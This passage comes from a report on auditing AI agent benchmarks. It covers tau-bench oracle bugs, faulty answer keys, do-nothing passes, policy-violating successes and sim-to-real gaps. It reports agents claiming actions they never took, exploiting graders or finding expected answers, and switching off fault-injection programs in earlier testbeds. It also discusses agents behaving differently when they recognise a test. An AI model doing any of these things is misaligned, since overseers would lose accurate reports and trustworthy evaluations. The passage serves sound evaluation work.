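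The error affected 4,320 runs on 30 retail tasks. Chen couldn't reproduce them by rerunning the agents, because the provider offered neither fixed model versions nor a way to fix the randomness. But because the backend was deterministic, Chen could rebuild each final state by executing the saved tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool replies matched the saved ones exactly. The new verdicts also matched the saved ones on 137 runs that had reached the step limit, whose original labels were correct because those runs never went through the faulty code.

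After the correction, 2,883 runs passed the database check instead of 4,194. To count as a full success, a run must also include any required text in the agent's messages, so the number of full successes is lower. Of the 4,073 runs that Chen had recorded as successes, 1,244 were failures, and none of the recorded failures were successes.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Recorded rank | Corrected rank |
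|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

DeepSeek's original lead was 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. After the correction, it was 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6 points. The top two Qwen models are too close to rank. The bug turned most database failures into passes, so agents with more failures could gain more from it. The effect also varied by task, with half of the tasks losing 19 points or more and nine losing over 40.

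### Eight checks for an oracle

Chen's audit method has eight checks. Five of them concern the state of the database:

- Scoring a run doesn't change the database.
- Scoring the same run twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same data.
- Scoring the runs in a different order doesn't change the verdicts.
- If the oracle crashes partway through, it restores the database and reports the error.
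- After the session ends, the database still holds what the agent left, and the list of the agent's actions has no additions.

The other three are known-answer controls, which use runs whose correct verdict the tester knows in advance:

- A run that does nothing fails, and so does one that states the required text without making the required changes.
- The reference solution passes.
- A run that writes a required output in another accepted form passes.

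The state checks alone would miss an oracle that passes everything without changing the data. An oracle like τ-bench's, which gives the right verdict the first time, could go undetected if only the controls were used.

To measure how well the checks work, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in oracles. With the first three, the oracle changed the database without restoring it, restored it only when nothing had gone wrong, or did not restore the list of actions. The fourth made the oracle's verdicts depend on earlier runs. With the other three, the oracle passed everything, ignored the database, or rejected harmless differences in how an output was written. Chen wrote 21 defective oracles and tried each on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain.

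In six of the 63 cases, Chen's tests couldn't show that the altered oracle behaved any differently from the original. The checks caught 54 of the remaining 57 (95%) and did not flag a repaired oracle. Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, so the 95% is not an estimate of how many unknown bugs the checks would find. The retail and airline tasks share scoring code, so they are not independent tests.

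The three misses were the same defect in each setting, an oracle that crashes internally and hides the error. The check for mishandled crashes forces an error and examines what the oracle does next. If the oracle hides the error, the check finds no crash and records "not applicable" instead of reporting the defect. A tester can guard against this by investigating every "not applicable" result instead of counting it as a pass.

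Chen also tried the method on AppWorld, but it didn't work there. The audit has to create a correct final state and check that the oracle passes it, but AppWorld produces its reference run only inside its own software, and Chen couldn't rebuild the state from the recorded calls. Three of 21 tasks seemed usable but were false positives, so Chen reports no detection rate for AppWorld. Designers could make this kind of audit possible by letting outside code load the expected final state.

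### Wrong answer keys

All eight checks assume that the reference solution is correct. If it isn't, an oracle can pass the whole audit and still fail every agent that solves the task correctly.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task in τ-bench's retail and airline domains and found errors in the stored solutions. In one retail task, the solution exchanges an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the solution sends a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither.

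Rabanser and colleagues report that this review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including ambiguous requests and wrong answers, so they tested agents on only the other 26. Cuadron and colleagues also describe 53 of the 115 retail requests and 31 of the airline requests as lacking detail. The airline figure is higher than 24, so the two counts must use different standards. In one example, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the oracle accepts only one of them.

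Other keys were correct but too narrow. For one flight booking, the agent could include either no checked bags or three free ones, but the key accepted only the first option. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in OSWorld, where the checkers missed valid alternative paths in eight solutions. Such keys make a different route look like a mistake, as did the fixed paths that hid recovery in the tool-chain experiment.

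Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these problems limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They corrected the keys, added the missing details to the requests and released the result as τ-bench Verified. The table gives each model's average success rate over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
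| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 had the lowest score on the original airline tasks and the highest on the corrected ones. The differences between models on the original tasks were small enough to be chance, but GPT-5's gain of almost 34 points was too large for that. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answer keys and how much from clearer requests.

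Repeating the runs won't reveal a wrong answer key, because a good agent will fail the task 20 times out of 20, which looks like a consistent weakness in the agent. Wrong labels also distort the measured accuracy of warning signals. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence looked better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks. Testers should start with the tasks that strong agents never solve, and read the reference solution before the transcripts.

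### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that stops immediately, without reading anything or replying, passes 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Its airline score is slightly higher than GPT-4o's average in 2024. Because the agent does the same thing on every run, its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for any k.

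An agent that does nothing passes some tasks because some customers ask for things the policy forbids. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking, refuse and explain why, which leaves the database unchanged. If the task requires no particular text, the oracle passes both a well-explained refusal and an agent that crashed at the start. An agent that prints all the data it can find scores slightly higher, at 40% and 9.6%, because its output happens to include some of the required text.

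Correcting the answer keys only partly prevents agents from passing by doing nothing. In at least three airline tasks, the original key contained no actions, although the customer's request called for a cancellation, a change of flights or a new booking. The final data therefore matched the key only if the agent didn't do the work. The corrections removed those false passes, but the corrected key for the delayed flight now contains no certificate or other change, so an agent that does nothing still leaves the right data.

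Testbeds should keep some of these tasks, because agents need to know when to refuse. The tester can require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and explained its decision. The tester can also run a do-nothing agent and publish its score beside the others.

Some of the defects described above have since been fixed. Chen's published software includes an oracle that restores the database, and τ-bench Verified has corrected answer keys. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks uses the cleaned subset for its main results and keeps the 50-task version for comparison. However, Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that τ²-bench had carried over the old airline and retail errors. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version of the tasks each agent attempted.

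### Correct results reached improperly

An agent can leave the right data and still break rules on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured this with three models on τ-bench, running each task four times. GPT-5 read the transcripts together with the policy and the correct answers. It checked whether the agent:

- followed the policy;
- described the policy correctly;
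- did what it claimed to have done;
- reported data accurately;
- respected the customer's wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

A success that broke any of these six conditions counted as improper.

| Model and domain | Success | Success without violations | Improper share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
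| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi when graded by final state, but lower when violations were counted. GPT-5's chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a retail task fell from 58% to 24%.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. Their published checks cover only violations that the judge reported, so they don't show how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs.

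The share of improper successes is a poor measure of harm, because it counts an unanswered question the same as an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Some violations may also reflect errors in the answer key. To pass under the original key for the delayed flight, an agent had to break the airline's policy by sending the certificate.

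The simulated customer also caused some accidental passes. It sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to act. If the correct result was no change, the agent could pass even though it had been about to make a change.

Two other tests also found many improper successes. In a τ²-bench sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had 58 runs with perfect scores. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one broken procedure in 48 of them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those broke a procedural rule. The most common problem, in 164 of the 254, was a missing permission. Across all runs, agents exchanged patient information without consent 584 times, which is itself a harm that a correct final record doesn't undo.

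A good time to check whether an agent followed procedure is just before it changes the data. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses this point in τ²-bench, where each tool is marked as read-only or able to change data, so a program can identify every attempted change. Few steps need checking, since Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14% to 18% of agents' steps in τ-bench changed anything. A program can then check conditions such as a delivery date, but a person or a judge model may still need to read the conversation to determine whether the customer agreed to the change.

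### Checking only the low scores

A tester with limited time might review only the runs with suspiciously low scores. Such runs are worth checking on the ClawEnvKit benchmark, because Li and colleagues' scoring rules reduce the score to zero after a single forbidden action or prohibited word. For example, if "password" were prohibited, an agent that correctly reported "I did not share the password" would get zero.

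But a search among low scores can find only runs that the oracle scored too low. It could have found some of τ-bench's wrong keys, but not the 1,244 false successes in Chen's data, the do-nothing passes or the improper successes, because those runs all scored well. It would also miss an error that lowered a score from, say, 0.9 to 0.6, if 0.6 didn't look suspicious.

ClawEnvKit has some protection against false passes. Its simulated services log the tool calls, so an agent can't pass a check on that log by describing an action it never took. But a language model writes each task, its data and its scoring rules, and a single model call judges whether the task is feasible. If the rules omit something the user asked for, an agent that also omits it can get full marks. The best way to look for this would be to compare a random sample of high-scoring runs with the original requests.

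### Scores with missing records

Sometimes nobody can tell whether the oracle was right, because the saved records don't show the outcome. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, compared saved runs with a checklist for each task and gave each run one of three labels. The evidence supports success, contradicts it or is insufficient to decide. If P runs have support, U are undecided and N is the total, they report a range instead of a single score:

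```
[P / N, (P + U) / N]
```

For example, if 70 of 100 runs have evidence of success, 20 have evidence of failure and 10 are undecided, the success rate is between 70% and 80%. It is 70% if all the undecided runs failed and 80% if they all succeeded.

| Testbed | Reported score | Range the evidence supports | Undecided runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| τ³-bench, retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
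| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

AndroidWorld's range is wide because many records don't include the phone's state after the run. The records for the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, are almost complete, but in 24 of 300 runs the score disagrees with the recorded actions. The reported score for these tasks is above the top of their range.

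Unlike a confidence interval, this range describes the runs that took place, and more runs won't narrow it if they lack the same records. *AgentEval* (2026) derives a similar range by assuming that every run has a definite outcome and that every label other than "undecided" is correct. The derivation doesn't require the undecided runs to resemble the others.

Leaving out the undecided runs does require that. In the example above, it would give 70 out of 90, or 78%. If runs with missing records fail more often, perhaps because a crash caused both the failure and the missing records, this figure is too high. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) excludes incomplete runs from its reported results but records the reason for each exclusion, so readers can look for such a pattern.

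A deterministic mock backend should rarely leave a run undecided, because the tester can save the final database and, if it goes missing, rebuild it from the saved tool calls, as Chen did. But complete records don't guarantee a sound oracle. Gao and Zhou note blind spots in AppWorld's oracle, even though AppWorld's score matched the evidence exactly.

### Passing by exploiting the grader

An agent can also pass by exploiting the test. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes the danger that an agent might find the expected answer or use a bug in the simulated world as a shortcut. The final state may then be exactly right, in which case an oracle that checks only the data will pass the run. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) therefore treats the correctness of a result and the source of the information behind it as separate things to audit.

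A tester can isolate the agent from the stored data and log everything it reads. Varying the tasks, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, also helps because agents with web access may find the answers to a fixed set of tasks online.

### A checklist for testers

- **Score a finished run twice and compare the database before and after.** This would have exposed τ-bench's missing restore.
- **Make the oracle crash on purpose, and investigate any check that reports "not applicable".** Chen's audit missed the oracle that hid its own errors.
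- **Compare every reference solution with the request and the policy, and list all acceptable final states.** τ-bench's keys included an exchange for the identical item and rejected three free bags.
- **Run a do-nothing agent and publish its score.** It passed 38% of the original airline tasks.
- **Check the rules before each change to the data.** At least 27% of each model's successes in Cao and colleagues' tests were improper.
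- **Review a random sample of passes as well as suspicious failures.** A review of low scores alone would have missed all 1,244 false successes in Chen's data.
- **Save every tool call, reply and final database, and report undecided runs as a range.** Half of the AndroidWorld runs lacked enough evidence to decide the outcome.
- **Keep the answers and the oracle out of the agent's reach.** A correct final state doesn't show whether the agent solved the task or found the answer.

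## Comparisons of simulated results with real systems

An oracle that meets all of these checks can still pass an agent that fails in deployment, because the oracle checks only the simulation. To find out how often this happens, a tester has to run the same tasks on the real system and compare the verdicts.

### Scoring a simulator

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two measures for such matched trials:

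- **Verdict fidelity** is the share of trials in which the simulated and real verdicts agree.
- **False clearance risk** is the share of simulated passes that fail on the real system.

Suppose a refund agent attempts 100 tasks on a mock, then the same tasks on a test account at the real shop:

| | Real pass | Real fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Simulated fail | 2 | 18 | 20 |

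Verdict fidelity is 90%, and false clearance risk is 10% (8 of 80). *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the simulated score minus the real one. Here the verdicts differ on ten tasks, but that gap is only 6 points (80% minus 74%) because the two wrong failures offset two of the eight wrong passes.

A simulator that passes almost nothing can have a low false clearance risk, so the tester should also report how many trials passed and how many had no usable evidence. Like precision, false clearance risk depends on how often the agent fails, so a figure for one agent doesn't apply to another.

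### Smart lights that passed in simulation

Zhan and colleagues measured false clearances in a home with smart lights. They ran the same commands in SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, and on the real lights, with a camera as an independent check. Before each session, they tested whether the camera could tell if a light was on or off. The difference in brightness had to be at least 10 units and at least 20 times the usual variation between frames. Two early sessions, one at dusk and one at midday, failed this test, and the team discarded them.

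The main comparison used 240 trials with scripted commands, so no agent's choices could affect the result. The simulator passed all 240. The number of real failures depended on what the team counted as success:

| Requirement | Real failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The reported state is correct as soon as the command completes | 240 |
| The reported state is correct after a chosen short delay | 20 |
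| The camera shows the correct state after that delay | 42 |
| The light ends up in the correct state | 0 |

The camera detected 42 failures, all after a command to switch a light off and at delays of up to a quarter of a second. In an earlier pilot, the camera still showed the light on in all five "off" trials at a delay of 0.1 seconds, and all five lights later went out.

Of the 240 trials, 42 (17.5%) failed the camera check, though most people would call all 240 successful. The failures matter if another step depends on the light already being off, or if an agent checks too early and repeats the command. The failure rate also reflects the delays the team chose, and would have been lower with more trials at longer delays.

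The timing of the check can change an agent's score in a simulator too. Zhan and colleagues cite a SimuHome result in which waiting three seconds before the check raised one agent's success rate on light changes from 44% to 62%.

The team also repeated the lights test with agents that chose their own actions. One agent, which planned its steps first, took the expected action in all 32 trials. The camera showed a failure in 12 of them, but every light eventually reached the correct state. Another agent took the expected action in only 23 of 32 trials, so the team reported no failure rate for it. If an agent acts differently in the simulator and on the real lights, a difference in the outcome doesn't show whether the simulator was wrong.

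### Predicting which passes will fail

The team used its early trials to forecast which later passes would fail. It grouped trials by the requirement, the direction of the change and the arrangement of devices, and estimated the risk in each group as

```
risk = (failures + 0.5) / (simulated passes + 1)
```

If 7 of 20 runs failed, the forecast failure rate is 36%. If none failed, it is 2.4% instead of zero. The team set these forecasts before testing a new arrangement, in which a door sensor switched a lamp. The runs in this test used the home's real control software connected to simulated devices.

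The table shows each method's Brier score for the camera check. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast risk and the outcome (1 for a failure and 0 for a success), so lower is better.

| Forecast | First 36 trials | Next 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rates by arrangement and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Past response times of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
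| SimVerity's grouped risks | 0.111 | 0.088 |

SimVerity's forecasts beat those based on arrangement and delay in all eleven sessions. But the simple record of each device's response times did much better in the second set, where the team controlled the room's lighting, and won seven of the eight sessions in that set. Six of those eight sessions had identical outcomes in every trial, so the set provides less evidence than eight independent sessions would.

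Zhan and colleagues also compared a second simulator's verdicts with 160 of the stored trials. Accepting only the trials that both simulators passed lowered the false clearance risk slightly, from 18.75% to 17.5%. The two simulators never disagreed when both gave a verdict, and the improvement came from 40 trials at the shortest delay, for which the second simulator couldn't give one. Two simulators that make the same simplifying assumption will share the errors it causes, much as two judge models can share errors.

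### From lights to refunds

Business software can have the same problem as the lights, because a service may accept a command before carrying it out. A shop's `refund` function might return "R-1" at once and send the money overnight. How the software reports its state seems to matter more than the hardware. Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in 200 trials at two other sites, where the control software generally reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. The cameras at those sites couldn't time changes of less than a second, so the team drew no conclusion about them.

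The percentages from the lights don't apply to refunds. The lights were briefly wrong before they were right, whereas a refund may look right for two days until the bank rejects it because Dana has closed her card account. The tester should therefore decide when the result has to be true and check it then. The best independent check for a refund is the payment provider's own record, which serves the same purpose as the camera did for the lights.

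### What small mocks leave out

Each difficulty that a small mock leaves out can hide a failure:

| Missing from the mock | Failure it can hide |
|---|---|
| Results split into pages | The agent treats the first page as the complete list |
| Delays and updates that take time to spread | The agent reads an old value and repeats an action |
| Logins that expire | The agent stops halfway or keeps sending rejected calls |
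| Other users | The agent overwrites a change made since it looked |
| Unclear requests | The agent guesses instead of looking up the answer |
| Long histories | The agent loses an earlier instruction among later records |
| Rare inputs | The agent sends a value that the service doesn't accept |

When somebody switched on a television by hand in the smart home, its reported state stayed out of date every time, for about 160 seconds or more in the two cases the team could time best. Opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded changes, so an agent that acted on every one would have acted too often. Ding and Wang add that real services may personalise results, shuffle search rankings or limit the number of requests. They also point out that a service can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, which applies to a deterministic mock too.

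*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) tested 21 mostly small models on single-step tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. Typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Timeouts, rejected logins, request limits and similar errors lowered it by about 30%, and misleading information about tools by about 40%. In every run that tested timeouts and similar errors, an error replaced the tool's first reply, whereas few tool errors reached the agent in Rabanser and colleagues' milder test.

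Even these tests simplify real use. An agent gets full credit if it calls the correct tool again after the error. But repeating a call after a login expires won't work until the agent logs in again, and repeating a refund request that timed out may pay the customer twice.

Unclear requests are a problem even when the missing information is available. In one task from *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to send a message to "my supervisor, Song Ke". The supervisor's identifier was in the data for Lark, a workplace app, but one agent sent the message through a different app to a recipient it had made up. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 scored 47% on email tasks but 23% on tasks in note-taking and document apps, a gap they attribute to the difficulty of working with long texts.

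A vague request can still have a fixed answer. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) uses deliberately brief requests across 32 applications and checks the results with scripts. The designer could similarly shorten Dana's message to "The lamp is broken, please refund it" and keep the delivery dates, which show that only the newer lamp is still within the 30-day limit.

It is also easy to write a mock with only English requests, which would miss errors that arise in other languages. Liu and colleagues report that, in a study of tool calls in several languages, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its arguments in the customer's language. At the refund desk, an agent might enter the Chinese word for "card" as the payment method, and the `refund` function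 would reject it.

### When 200 records become 14,000

Suppose the shop recalls a kettle and asks the agent to refund everyone who bought one. The mock contains 200 orders, six of them for the kettle, and its search tool returns all 200. The agent calls the tool once, issues six refunds and reports that it has refunded every affected customer. The final state is correct, and the agent passes all 20 runs.

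The real shop has 14,000 orders, and its service returns them 200 at a time with a marker for the next page. The agent again calls the tool once, so it receives only the first 200. If 3% of orders are for the kettle, 420 customers are affected. The agent finds about six of them, issues their refunds and sends the same closing message, leaving about 414 customers without a refund.

More runs on the mock can't reveal this failure, because the agent never has to ask for a second page. The mock doesn't need 14,000 records to test this, only smaller pages:

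```
list_all_orders(state, page = 1):
    rows = all orders in state, sorted by order number
    start = (page - 1) × 50
    return rows from start to start + 49,
           next_page = page + 1 if more rows remain,
                       otherwise none
```

With 50 orders per page, the mock now has four pages. If some of the kettles are on later pages, an agent that stops after the first page will fail.

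An agent that reads all four pages may still fail at the real shop, which has 70 pages. At 40 tokens per order, each page adds 8,000 tokens to the conversation, so 70 pages add 560,000. Since every model call resends the conversation so far, the run would use about 20 million input tokens. At the earlier price of $2 per million, it would cost about $40 instead of 8 cents, before any discount for repeated text. Some models would reach their context limit before finishing. A good agent would use a search filter or write a short program to read the pages, but the mock tests this only if it offers those options and has enough records to make them necessary.

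### Comparisons with live services

Few published studies seem to compare an agent's results on a coded mock of a business service with its results on the live service. Zhan and colleagues say that nobody had systematically measured how well passing a test in simulation predicts performance in physical deployment. For customer-support software, the obstacles that led Laskar and colleagues to simulate their tools also make live comparisons difficult.

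The nearest comparison is in web research. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, ran the same tasks on the live web and on saved copies of web pages, using the same models and surrounding software.

| Tasks | Model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
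| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Every score was higher with saved pages than on the live web, but the difference ranged from 7 to 38 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from the saved-page scores would not have accurately predicted the live ones. The better model in each pair stayed ahead, but GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama was 4 points on the live web and 35 with saved pages.

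Some live runs failed because a page had disappeared, a site had blocked the agent, or advertisements had filled the space available for text. The saved collection also made the search easier, because Zhu and colleagues built it from the benchmarks' official reference sources and checked it by hand. It contained the needed evidence and left out much of the irrelevant material on the web. They warn that the difference between live and saved runs is therefore not due to an unstable web alone.

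The software around the model could matter even more. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.8% on the research tasks with the benchmark's original software and 26.3% with UniACE's, using the live web. Even a perfect mock will give a misleading score if the tester runs the agent with different instructions and control software than the company will deploy.

### A fuller live environment

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment between a small mock and a company's real systems. Agents diagnose and repair failures in running cloud applications, such as a hotel-booking site or a social network. SREGym creates real defects, for example by setting a wrong network port or making a disk return errors. A program then checks whether the application has recovered, and a judge model grades the diagnosis.

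The applications can also fail in ways that depend on timing. In one of the 90 problems, requests time out after 50 milliseconds and the software retries each one up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power causes so many retries that the application stays overloaded after the shortage ends. A mock that only returns stored replies can't reproduce this, because the overload depends on thousands of requests affecting each other.

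Clark and colleagues tested each agent with and without unrelated disturbances, such as a component that briefly crashes and recovers. The table shows how often it both diagnosed and repaired the failure:

| Agent and model | Quiet system | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 26.7% |

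Agents often took the first unusual thing they saw as the cause and stopped looking. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 lost 15 points, twice as many as the other two strong agents, and fell from second place to third. It had been almost level with the agent that overtook it on the quiet system, so the change in rank means less than the difference in points lost.

This realism is expensive. Runs averaged between 410,000 and 1.98 million tokens, about 13 to 62 times as many as the short refund task in the earlier budget. At $2 per million tokens, that would be roughly 80 cents to $4 per run, plus the cost of the computers running the applications. Repairs took 6 to 22 minutes on average, counting timed-out runs as 30 minutes. Clark and colleagues could afford only four combinations of agent and model, with three runs per problem.

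SREGym's largest application has 40 services, while large companies run thousands. Clark and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent is safe to use on real systems. They also argue against testing on saved snapshots, because agents can't try something and see how the system responds. This is a good objection to snapshots that only the tester can change. A deterministic mock does respond to the agent's actions, but only in the ways its designer programmed.

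### Agents that recognise a test

A simulated pass can also mislead if the agent notices the simulation. The refund desk has three customer orders, a date that never changes and refund numbers that start at R-1. A model might infer from these details that no real money is involved and take either more or less care than it would in service. Some testbeds even expose the programs that create the faults. Clark and colleagues report that agents could find these programs and switch them off in two testbeds that preceded SREGym, which hides them.

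Repeated runs don't expose this problem if the agent notices the same clues every time. The comparisons above don't show how much it affected their results, because they don't separate its effect from those of other differences between the simulated and real worlds.

A deterministic backend makes it fairly easy to measure how signs of a test change an agent's behaviour. The tester can run each task in two versions that require the same actions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, order numbers and surrounding records. A difference in success rates or broken rules would show that the signs affect behaviour. No difference would be weaker evidence that they don't, because the agent may recognise both versions as tests. Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can help, but an agent may notice without writing it down. Asking the agent before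 the run whether the situation is a test would suggest the idea to it.

### Ways to improve the match

As in ClawsBench, Wang and colleagues compared their mocks with replies from a real service. They recorded how the real tools responded to valid and deliberately invalid arguments, and a language model then wrote code to imitate that behavior. They tested the code on 50 real calls to Lark, half of which had succeeded, and recreated the data that each call had depended on.

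| | Mock written from documentation | Mock written from recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Same success or failure as Lark | 58% | 94% |
| Accepted a call that Lark rejected | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Rejected a call that Lark accepted | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The documentation was a poor guide because the mock written from it included rules that Lark doesn't have and missed some that it does. The 94% is a fair estimate only if the 50 calls were not used to write the code. It also measures only the tools' replies, so it doesn't show how well an agent's score on the mock predicts its success on Lark.

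When an agent fails in service, the company can copy the relevant records, remove personal details and add the case to the testbed. Zhou and colleagues based each of their 22 disturbances on a reported software fault or a published study. In one reported case, the agent software froze when two servers offered tools with the same name. Some evidence suggests that training on these cases helps. A small model trained on altered requests and tool descriptions recovered about 27% of the accuracy it had lost to timeouts and similar errors, which were not in its training. But that test used the same benchmark, not a live service.

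In a shadow run, the agent receives copies of real requests and reads real data, but the software blocks its changes and records them. The company then compares these changes with what its staff did. Shadow runs include the unclear requests and long histories that a test designer might leave out. However, the customer can't answer the agent's questions, staff sometimes make mistakes, and any step that depends on a blocked change needs a simulated reply. Simulated replies can hide failures. The door-sensor test used the home's real control software and simulated only the devices, yet the camera showed failures in 38 of the 132 trials that had passed.

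In a **staged release**, the company lets the agent handle a small share of real requests, starting with actions that staff can reverse, and has a person check every result. This is the only one of the four methods that measures the deployed agent's complete effect. It needs many checked cases because, by the earlier rule, 300 requests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. The company should also wait long enough for a payment to bounce before it counts a refund as successful.

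### Whether failures say more than passes

A common argument is that failing a simple simulated task is strong evidence that an agent will fail on the real service, but passing is only weak evidence that it will succeed, because the real service has all the difficulties of the simple task and more. An agent that can't refund the right lamp from a list of three orders is unlikely to do so from a list of 14,000.

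Suppose, for example, that an agent fit for service passes a simple task 95% of the time and an unfit one passes it 60% of the time. A pass is then only about 1.6 times as likely from the fit agent as from the unfit one (0.95/0.60), while a failure is eight times as likely from the unfit agent (0.40/0.05).

But this depends on the test being sound. If the answer key is wrong on 30% of tasks, so that every agent fails them, the fit agent passes 66.5% of the time and the unfit one 42%. A pass is as informative as before, but a failure is now only 1.7 times as likely from an unfit agent as from a fit one (0.58/0.335), down from 8 times with a correct key (0.40/0.05).

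A mock that rejects valid calls does similar damage, and the one written from Lark's documentation rejected 13 of 25 valid calls. Unsuitable control software can also make an agent fail a task it could do in real use. In UniACE, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one set of database tasks rose from 37% to 63%, apparently because the new software parsed its tool calls more reliably. A real service is sometimes easier to use than its mock, for example if it offers a search filter or a clearer error message.

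A pass can also justify more than the argument allows, if the claim is narrow and someone has compared the simulator with the real system on that point. In the smart home, the light eventually went off in all 240 trials, as the simulator's passes indicated, but those passes were poor evidence that it would be off within a quarter of a second.
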